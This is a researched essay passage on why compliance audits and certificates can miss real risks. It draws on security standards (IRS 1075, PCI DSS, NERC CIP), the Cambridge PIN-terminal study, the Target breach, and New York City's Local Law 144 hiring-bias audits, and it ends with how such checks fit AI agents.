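Researchers have much better evidence that people misunderstand what an audit covers. In financial auditing, the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors provide is called the expectation gap. For *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), ACCA, a professional body for accountants, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries, and only 34% correctly identified the auditor's role. The right answer was that an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are true and fair, while the wrong answers described the auditor as verifying the accounts. Many people might miss that distinction, so the survey may understate how well the public understands audits.

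When ACCA asked whether companies would stop failing if auditors did their job properly, 55% of respondents said yes. An audit can reveal some signs of trouble, but a company with accurate accounts can still lose its customers and fail.

The public's misunderstanding accounts for only part of the gap. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews dozens of surveys, including one that Brenda Porter published in New Zealand in 1993. Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations and 16% to auditors who performed their existing duties badly. The remaining 50% came from deficient standards, meaning that people reasonably expected auditors to do things the standards did not require. The payment agent's audit has a similar mismatch, since a buyer might reasonably expect somebody to have tested the agent with hostile emails. Porter's percentages describe what people in one country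 thought about auditors, so they may not hold for AI audits.

Explaining more in the audit report does not reliably narrow the expectation gap. Quick describes a 1991 British study in which an expanded report changed business students' perceptions of the audit but also raised their expectations about matters the report did not cover. A later British study found that an expanded report narrowed the gap without creating new misunderstandings. An AI vendor that adds ten pages about its bias testing could therefore also make some buyers more confident about its security.

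According to ACCA, the UK's competition authority has remarked that most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. It is unclear whether a certificate alone makes them more trusting. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews studies with mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased users' trust, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of leading AI companies assign assurance levels, which would let people see how much confidence an audit warrants without reading the full report.

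In one documented example, courts have relied on passed checks of software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. Laboratories must test the software before using it in a case, and a standard called ASB 018 sets out how. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to set limits on the software's use based on the failures they observed in testing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five published reports of such tests and concludes that all five could count as compliant, although none set such limits.

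In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results as evidence. The judge weighed other factors too, so compliance may not have decided the matter. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, other federal courts excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside the range in which the laboratories had shown that it worked. A judge can compare the samples with that range only if the laboratory has set one.

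## Security certificates that covered the wrong attacks

Security standards for payment cards, tax records and the electric grid are older than those for AI, so they offer better evidence of the security gaps that can remain when an organisation complies in full. In 2020 Stevens and colleagues examined three such standards by imagining an organisation that did exactly what was required and nothing more, then asking how its security could still fail.

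IRS Publication 1075 covers government agencies that receive federal tax information. PCI DSS, which the researchers read in its 2016 version, covers payment card data. NERC CIP 007-6 belongs to a family of standards for the companies that run the North American electric grid.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, first read the IRS document separately, line by line. Smaller groups then read the other two. They recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could lead to poor security, and kept only those the group accepted unanimously. They sorted the remaining 148 concerns by root cause.

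| Root cause | Meaning | IRS 1075 | PCI DSS | NERC CIP 007-6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | The text leaves out steps that a secure process needs | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Data vulnerability | Following the text creates the conditions for a data breach | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Ambiguous specification | Readers can interpret the text in several ways, some of them unsafe | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
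| Unenforceable control | Nobody can enforce the text as written | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |

The IRS document describes how to restore a system from a backup after an attack, but doesn't require technicians to check the backup first. An agency could follow the procedure exactly and reinstall the attacker's software.

The researchers found no rule in NERC's CIP standards for the electric grid requiring companies to try software patches on a test system before installing them on the live one. They rated this risk extremely high because a faulty patch could cut power to a hospital.

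PCI DSS includes two checks that apply only if a company already has a certain safeguard, such as automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices. A company without the safeguard passes automatically, while one that has it can fail. The researchers thought this case did little harm, but it gives a cautious manager a reason not to install the safeguard.

More than half of the 148 concerns are under-defined processes, in which the standard addresses a real danger but omits a step. In the payment agent's case, by contrast, no item on the list dealt with hostile email. The closest parallel is a provision of PCI DSS that limits its safeguards to the part of a network that holds card data. A company could pass while leaving the rest of its network unprotected, and an attacker could enter there and move into the part that holds card data. The researchers expected such attacks to be rare,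 because several defences would have to fail, but to do severe damage when they happened.

The IRS document also shows how old text survives when one organisation copies from another. Of the document's 81 concerns, 40 are in a single section, which the IRS had copied from older versions of a NIST catalogue of controls that NIST had since updated twice. The outdated text included a rule that users must change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down.

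The number of concerns is a poor guide to which standard is best. Stevens and colleagues call the IRS document the weakest and the NERC standard the strongest, but both have about 26 or 27 concerns for every 100 controls, compared with about five in PCI DSS. Some controls are far broader than others, so this ratio doesn't show which standard is best either.

### What the experts confirmed

The researchers asked four compliance experts to judge 49 of the concerns. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. An expert could confirm a concern only after seeing the problem or its consequences in a real organisation.

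These totals combine standards with very different results. Two officials at New York City Cyber Command, who could search their own network for the problems, confirmed 17 of 20 concerns about the IRS document. An expert on PCI DSS confirmed 18 of 20. But the expert on the grid standard, who had helped write many of NERC's standards, confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible. He pointed out that other NERC documents strengthen the same systems. The researchers had read CIP 007-6 on its own, so those other documents may cover some of its apparent gaps.

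The 49 concerns also overrepresent the more serious risks. To keep each survey to about an hour and a half, the researchers chose a sample that included all three extremely high risks and most of the high ones. These two levels make up about half of the sample but only 19% of the full list of 148, so experts might not confirm the same share of the full list. *How to Hack Compliance*, a companion paper by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues on their methods, adds that a different team using the same method might find different concerns.

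New York officials rejected two concerns because the city did more than the standard required. For example, it encrypted entire tax records, which protected the names of spouses and children that the IRS document had left out. The researchers replied that another agency might not do the same.

The study shows that perfect compliance can leave serious gaps. It does not show how much protection the standards provide, because it did not measure breaches or compare organisations that follow a standard with similar ones that don't.

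It also assumes that organisations treat a standard as a checklist. NIST told the researchers that nobody had intended these documents as checklists, but all four experts had themselves seen auditors go through them line by line. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a visit from three IRS auditors in early 2018.

### Reporting a flaw in a standard

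Software companies usually have a way to receive reports of security flaws. Stevens and colleagues found no equivalent for any of the three standards, so they tried whatever contacts they could find.

The researchers approached the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. US-CERT, a federal team that handles software vulnerabilities, told them that it could record a flaw only in a specific piece of software. MITRE, which runs the main public list of such flaws, considered compliance documents outside its remit. Several staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but the department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

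The researchers had better channels for reporting their findings on the other two standards, mainly because they already had partners there. The grid expert promised to raise their recommendations when NERC next revised its standards, which he expected to take years. For PCI DSS, a member of the industry council that publishes the standard passed the findings to the group drafting version 4. The researchers then heard that the group had already extended the rules from the card-data segment to the whole network. The published version 4 does not go that far, since it still lets a company isolate its card data to reduce the part of the network that an assessor examines.

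### Measures beyond compliance

Few organisations do only what a standard requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 40 security professionals in US government, healthcare, finance and other essential services. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures against risks that compliance did not cover. Only ten thought compliance protected their organisation from most threats, and seven of those ten had added measures anyway.

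The most common addition was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Thirty-two respondents had it, and 16 used threat modeling. When asked which threats compliance missed, 12 respondents mentioned sophisticated attackers, 10 new threats and 7 insiders. One complained that published standards "serve only to resolve known or historic issues".

Twenty-one respondents volunteered that a past security incident had led them to add measures. An incident is a damaging way to learn that a checklist doesn't fit, and organisations may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Some organisations bought defences that had little to do with what had gone wrong, partly to show senior managers that they were doing something.

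Extra measures can fail for the same reasons as the required ones. Eleven respondents described measures that brought little or no benefit because of poor management. One organisation paid a six-figure sum for intrusion detection systems and left them in storage. Another had a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities, but the reports went into a backlog that nobody cleared.

The survey is small, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media. People who volunteer for a study of how organisations go beyond compliance may well be unusually interested in doing so. Respondents could also be wrong about what their standards require, though the researchers checked many of the added measures and found that nearly all went beyond the standards. The survey still makes it harder to believe that the typical organisation resembles the merely compliant one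 in the earlier study. A buyer who sees only a certificate can't tell whether a vendor does more than comply.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A standard for many organisations has to use general language. The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls, should be less limited by general language because each evaluation begins with a document about the product.

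The process has several steps:

1. A user group, an industry body or a government agency writes a protection profile, which sets out the threats, assumptions and security requirements for a type of product.
2. The vendor writes a security target, which describes its own product and the requirements it claims to meet. A target can adopt the requirements of a protection profile.
3. The target names an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which determines how deeply the evaluators will examine the product.
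4. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, evaluates the product against the target.
5. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

A high evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that the laboratory looked closely, but it may not have looked for every relevant attack. If the security target leaves out an attack, an EAL4 evaluation gives no more reason than an EAL2 evaluation to think that the product resists it. What the vendor includes in the security target therefore matters at least as much as the level.

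Protection profiles can be poor as well. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) say that anyone can propose one for any purpose. They criticise a profile for cash machines whose writers "elected not to include any security policy" and missed many problems that specialists already knew about in 1999.

### The payment terminals that passed

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, studied the terminals on which British shoppers enter their PINs. The terminal sends the PIN to the chip on the shopper's bank card, which checks it. British banks had chosen cards that did not encrypt this exchange. A criminal who recorded it could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted strips.

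The researchers bought two widely used terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation that APACS, the British banks' trade association, had arranged under the name of the Common Criteria.

Both models could detect someone opening the case, and both protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico also had a fine mesh of wires to detect drilling. These measures mostly worked as intended, but they did little to protect the line that carried the customer's PIN and card details. The researchers used cheap equipment to record the data on that line without setting off an alarm. They repeated this in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they used.

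The requirements covered this attack, and the immediate failure was that somebody checked for it badly. Visa would accept a terminal if, for example, planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The researchers found that neither terminal met any of Visa's four alternative conditions. The protection profile that APACS used also required terminals to resist such devices.

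Drimer and colleagues doubted that any small, cheap terminal could fully protect its connection with the card, because an attacker might intercept the data inside the card slot. They described this attack but had not yet built it. If they were right, the profile relied on a protection that no such terminal could provide, and the better remedy was a card that could encrypt the PIN. The banks had issued cheaper cards instead, saving perhaps a dollar on each of 70 million accounts, and a laboratory that evaluates a terminal has no say in which cards the banks issue.

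The researchers recommended starting with whatever needs protection, such as the PIN, and checking every boundary it crosses between the customer, the terminal and the card. They wanted designers to record the results in a few pages, short enough for the engineers building each part to read. The engineers who designed the Ingenico's mesh might then have known that the card's data line needed protection too.

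### What the certifiers replied

The researchers sent a draft of their paper to the organisations involved in November 2007, three months before the broadcast. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It said tampering was harder than the researchers had described, criminals had simpler methods, and very few terminals in the UK had been affected. APACS may have been right about the simpler methods, but that doesn't affect whether the terminals met the requirements. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused defendants of stealing eight-figure sums.

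GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that served as the national certification body, said instead that the Ingenico was only Common Criteria "evaluated", not "certified". A certified product needs a public report and the certification body's oversight, and the Ingenico had neither. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated". APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report by a laboratory that it would not name.

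*PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a summary for the public by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, says that Visa and Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions. It also warns that banks were telling customers who complained of unexplained withdrawals that the system was secure. An approval that meant little technically could therefore still count against a customer in a dispute.

The researchers tested only two models, though manufacturers had offered more than 200 in Europe, so the case can't show how many certified terminals were unsafe. They blamed the lack of other public tests partly on merchants' fear of retaliation from their banks. To encourage more testing, they proposed a mandatory reward of $10,000 at level EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4 for anyone who found a flaw in equipment the public has to rely on.

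### Target's certificate and its breach

People who argue that compliance is not security often mention Target, the American retailer. *Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017) lists it among companies breached despite their certificates, and Stevens and colleagues also cite it. Target's chief financial officer, John J. Mulligan, stated in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (2014) that the security firm Trustwave certified the company as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013. Attackers reportedly entered Target's network 53 days later, on 12 November, and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards.

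The fullest early account of the Target breach is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff based on press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. The attackers first stole login details from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and contracts. They later reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card data as customers paid.

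The certificate seems partly mismatched to the attack. According to Target's annual report, the assessor found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The contractor's billing system was probably outside that portion. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity for remote access to the payment network, but a former manager said that Target rarely asked minor contractors for one. Target could therefore have had weak login checks for contractors without breaking the standard.

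The attackers still had to get from the billing system to the registers. The version of PCI DSS then in force required assessors to verify that a company had properly isolated its card data before excluding the rest of its network from the assessment. After the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its defences. According to NAFCU's *Krebs* (2015), Verizon's testers found "no controls limiting" access to any system, including the registers. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the news site that obtained Verizon's confidential report, adds that Target was not following its own password policy. The testers found working passwords in a file on several servers, and some systems still had weak or default ones. If these faults existed in September, Trustwave's assessors missed them even though the standard covered them.

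Verizon tested the network only after the breach, so some of what it found may not have been true in September. Someone could easily have saved a file of passwords on a server after the assessors left, but it seems much less likely that a company of Target's size removed its internal barriers in 53 days. A poor audit is therefore the more plausible explanation for the lack of isolation, though later changes could explain some of the password problems. Neither explanation can be confirmed without the assessors' working papers. Target testified to Congress that it was still investigating how the intruders had moved through its systems.

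Another failure had little to do with the certificate. Target's security software reportedly raised alerts from late November, around the time the attackers were installing the programs that would send out the stolen data, but the company's employees did not act on them. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that the employees may have taken the warnings for false alarms, which would be understandable if the system raised many false ones.

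Target's compliance was open to dispute. In March 2014, CBS News reported that the company expected to contest any claims by the card networks that it had not met the industry's standards. If such claims were correct, Target's certificate would still be misleading, but the case would not show that a compliant company can be breached.

The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a certificate for one part of a network gives little assurance against attacks that begin elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence that PCI DSS contains the wrong requirements, since several of the reported faults would have violated it. A single breach also can't show whether certified companies are safer than others. Every retailer that takes cards has to comply with PCI DSS, so lists of breached retailers will contain many with certificates. A useful comparison, like the one Edelman made for privacy seals, would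 need breach rates for similar companies with and without certificates.

Chandola, a security consultant at McAfee, describes a company that had locks and cameras on its payment terminals, as PCI DSS required, but had bought cheap ones. The locks opened easily, the cameras recorded nothing in the dark, and thieves tampered with the terminals. Chandola calls this "compliant, but not secure". However, the requirement addressed the right threat, and an assessor who tried the locks at night would have discovered the problem.

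### Fitting controls to risks in PCI DSS version 4

The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4 of PCI DSS in March 2022, and the last of its new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. Version 4 gives companies two ways to adapt the standard to their circumstances.

The customised approach lets a company replace a prescribed control with one of its own. Most requirements now have a stated objective, and the company has to show that its control achieves it. The company documents the control, analyses the risk, tests whether the control works and monitors it afterwards. The assessor then designs tests for that control instead of following the standard's usual procedure.

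For example, Stevens and colleagues had criticised the earlier version for relying on antivirus programs, which miss many attacks. Under the customised approach, a company could instead let its payment systems run only approved programs, if it showed that this kept malicious software out. An assessor with a fixed list might have failed that company for having no antivirus program, even if its systems were safer.

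A targeted risk analysis is also useful to companies that keep the prescribed controls. Version 4 lets a company decide how often to do some recurring tasks, such as inspecting card terminals for tampering. The company has to justify its choice with an analysis of what it wants to protect, the threats to it and whatever makes an attack more likely or more harmful, and review that analysis at least once a year. A shop might inspect its terminals daily if they are unattended, or weekly if they are behind a staffed counter. The analysis is a small threat model for a single task, and it addresses one of the researchers' complaints, that many controls had no timetable, without imposing the same timetable on everyone.

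Both methods start from requirements the council has already written. A company can change how it meets an objective or how often it performs a task, but neither method requires it to look for threats the standard omits. They are better suited to a control that fits badly than to a missing one, such as a test for hostile invoices on the payment agent's template.

The customised approach is also demanding. Companies that assess themselves with the council's questionnaires can't use it, which excludes many small merchants. For the rest, the assessor has to work out how to test a control that may exist at only one company. An assessor who lacks the time or skill to do this could approve a weaker control because the paperwork looks thorough. Assessors already have trouble with the ordinary requirements. Stevens and colleagues cite earlier research that found an "alarming gap" between PCI DSS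 as written and its enforcement in practice.

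## Hiring bias audits that measure one part of the process

PCI DSS version 4 gives companies some freedom to fit their checks to their own risks. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, prescribes one calculation for every employer that relies on hiring software. Employers have had to publish the results since the law took effect in July 2023, so researchers can see how a fixed bias audit works across many companies.

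### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that rejects everybody who scores below 50 therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but shows recruiters the score as one of several equal factors doesn't.

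Each year, an independent auditor measures how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool decides which applicants advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.80 for this ratio.

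Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. To audit these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The employer posts a summary of the audit on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied and can keep using the tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considers this a flaw in the law's design. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone sue the employer.

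### Different scores with the same ratio

The median is a convenient dividing line, but few employers hire exactly the top half of their applicants. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter, using two hypothetical groups whose scores each follow a bell curve with an average of 50. In one case, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, is 6 for group A and 14 for group B. The table shows the share of each group that would pass at three cut-offs.

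| Cut-off | Group A passing | Group B passing | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80, for group B |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20, for group A |

An audit under the law would report a ratio of 1.00 for both groups, whatever cut-off the employer used. If the groups were equally large and the employer interviewed only people who scored above 60, it would interview about five people from group B for every one from group A.

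Filippi and his co-authors also looked for this problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which scored people from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. They compared results by sex and by ethnicity for ten models, making 20 comparisons. In three of these, the ratio was below 0.80 at the company's real cut-off but not in the median test. So the median test was often adequate at this company, whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale, but it would probably do worse for employers that accept only a small share of applicants. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits under the law.

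Changing the cut-off can even reverse a gap. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants did, but white applicants were more likely to receive at least a 4. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates are imprecise, but an auditor who used only one of these cut-offs could have reported an advantage for Black and Hispanic applicants, for white applicants, or for neither.

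Filippi and his colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs. The simplest version of their average weights a cut-off that rejects 1% of applicants the same as one that rejects 95%. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can calculate the ratio at that cut-off instead.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

Software usually makes only some of the decisions between an application and a job. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

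She divides the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews and hires. The agency keeps no record of the keywords, the profiles that the platform left out, or the analyst's reasons. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, and its vendor does not disclose how it matches and ranks people.

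Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women got jobs at about 0.93 times the rate of men. The shortlisting figures were less even.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
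| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Such gaps can disappear from a final total when a later stage offsets them, because the ratios of successive stages multiply. If analysts shortlist women at 0.80 times the rate of men, and employers then hire shortlisted women at 1.25 times the rate of shortlisted men, the overall ratio is 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00. Anyone who compared only registrations with hires would see no gap, although shortlisting had excluded women at a higher rate than men. Similarly, in Barcelona, the differences between age groups were larger in shortlisting than in hiring.

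Gaps can also disappear when an auditor combines different kinds of job. In Barcelona, women did slightly better than men in part-time work and much worse in full-time work, so a combined figure would fall between the two. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies to 14.6% of those shortlisted, while in healthcare it rose by 4.9 percentage points.

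These gaps and samples are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The gaps still don't prove discrimination, because the data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records don't list gender. Galdón-Clavell also can't separate the effects of the platform from those of the analysts. The figure for hires may be the least reliable, since the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, a company that sells this broader kind of audit.

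A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), found the same effect of combining jobs. It covered about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended or rejected them based on how they played. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

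The researchers then examined each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination do. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and chance was an unlikely explanation. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against those applicants, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. About 26% of Black candidates' applications went to positions with adverse impact. Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, so an audit that reported only the pooled ratio of 0.90 could comply.

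### Would Barcelona have passed in New York?

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the Barcelona system non-discriminatory. She is describing an audit that compares registered candidates with hired ones, but the law doesn't require that comparison. As Gerchick and colleagues describe it, the auditor measures whom the tool advances or how it scores them. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines selection as any point at which a candidate moves to the next stage or drops out. Under either reading, a New York auditor would examine a stage before hiring, closer to where Galdón-Clavell found the gaps.

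An annual audit that treated the shortlist as the tool's output could have reported a low ratio of women's to men's selection rates in 2017 and an unremarkable one in 2022. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between men and women. If the two groups were about equally large, it shortlisted roughly 21% of men and 15% of women, a ratio of about 0.69. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to less than 1.3 points, which gives a ratio of about 0.87 or higher on the same assumption.

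However, analysts chose the shortlist, so the tool's own output was the set of profiles that TalentClue returned. An auditor would have struggled to calculate a selection rate from the agency's records, which don't show which candidates the platform left out. The agency could also have argued that the law didn't apply, because an analyst reviewed every returned profile by hand.

The law also doesn't require auditors to declare that a system has passed, but some do. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor described tools as having "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

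A narrower version of Galdón-Clavell's claim is sound. New York's auditors don't have to break down their results by salary, working hours or stage, and the law doesn't cover age at all. An audit could therefore meet every requirement without revealing that the Barcelona data contained nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. (Somebody may have removed these people when preparing the data, but an auditor would at least want to ask.)

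### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside a company can tell whether the law covers it, though Galdón-Clavell cites this as a finding about "covered employers". An employer without a report may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

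Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, nine were below 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), in which several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

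Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%, and the reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each.

Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Where an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, the researchers calculated how much each ratio could change. If all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.80.

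Some of the faults that Gerchick and colleagues found break the law, while others are consistent with it.

| Finding | Does it break the law? |
|---|---|
| In 86% of audits, the researchers could find no date on which the employer first used the tool | Yes |
| For 12 of 25 reports from 2023, they could find no report for 2024 | Yes, if the employer still used the tool and posted nothing new |
| Some auditors tested tools on invented data, including randomly generated scores | Not necessarily, since the law allows test data when real data are too few |
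| An employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data | No |
| In 62% of audits, they could not tell which job the tool was for | No |
| Auditors measured scores against the median, whatever cut-off the employer used | No, the law prescribes this |
| Auditors left out small groups, often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants | No, if the group was below 2% of the data |

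Better enforcement would correct the first two faults, but the last four could remain even if every employer obeyed the law. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to non-compliance, so most come from a mismatch between what the law tells auditors to calculate and what a job applicant would want to know.

### The State Comptroller's audit

Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that his office had examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one employer may account for several of them.

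According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 issues concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The city's staff had a workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper writes that they used neither. The department relied mainly on complaints, which often did not reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls were misrouted.

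The gap between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city checked badly, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. The Comptroller called the violations potential, and the 32 companies it reviewed had all published something, so the review left out employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

### The case for one fixed number

Local Law 144 sets the measure, so employers can't pick whichever one makes their software look best. A ratio of 0.60 is also harder to explain away than a general statement about fairness. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out that the impact ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require information about which applicants were suited to the job, which employers rarely have. They criticise the measure but welcome the law as a step towards standard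 audits. Their company sells software that does the work for much less than a manual audit costs.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues more generally for standard tests. Regulators can't design a separate procedure for every AI system, but an auditor who can submit test cases and observe the answers can use the same procedure on many systems, and can keep using it when a developer changes the model. Local Law 144 only partly fits this approach because it doesn't say what access an auditor must have.

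The law may also have changed some employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its hiring tools for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is that employers have to discuss what their tools do, though they can't tell whether this reduces discrimination. Without published audits, nobody could have discovered that some auditors were using random scores.

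These are good arguments for a fixed calculation, but not for this one. The ratios are also less comparable than they look, because auditors disagree about which group to use as the baseline. As a result, 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible by definition. A law could instead require ratios for each job, calculated at the employer's real cut-off. This would cost almost as little and be just as hard to evade. The main difficulty would be small numbers of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had enough data on Black applicants for fewer than half of the 1,746 positions they studied, so many employers would still have to combine some jobs.

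### Changes in 2026

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells audits under the law, report that the department refused to look for violations that no one had complained about or to investigate all 17 of the Comptroller's cases. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

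In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. If it comes, stricter enforcement should lead to more audits and fewer careless ones, but it won't by itself make auditors examine the hiring stages before and after the tool is used. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which requires research into how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

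## AI agents and frontier models under checks built for simpler systems

Hiring software gives each applicant a score or a decision, which an auditor can count. Many items on AI templates suit systems like this, which take in facts about a person and return a single result. An AI agent instead reads material from strangers, chooses among tools and takes many steps, some of them irreversible.

The table applies five common items to a bank's credit-scoring model and to the payment agent.

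| Item | What it can detect in the credit model | What it can detect in the payment agent | What it misses in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data (examples that developers kept out of training) | Wrong predictions about who will repay | Kinds of invoice that the agent often handles wrongly | Rare and costly actions, such as paying a thief |
| Group fairness ratio | One group getting loans less often than another | Late payment of small suppliers | Fraudulent payments |
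| Feature explanations | Heavy reliance on an unsuitable fact, such as a postcode | Words that strongly influenced one choice | The step at which a long task went wrong |
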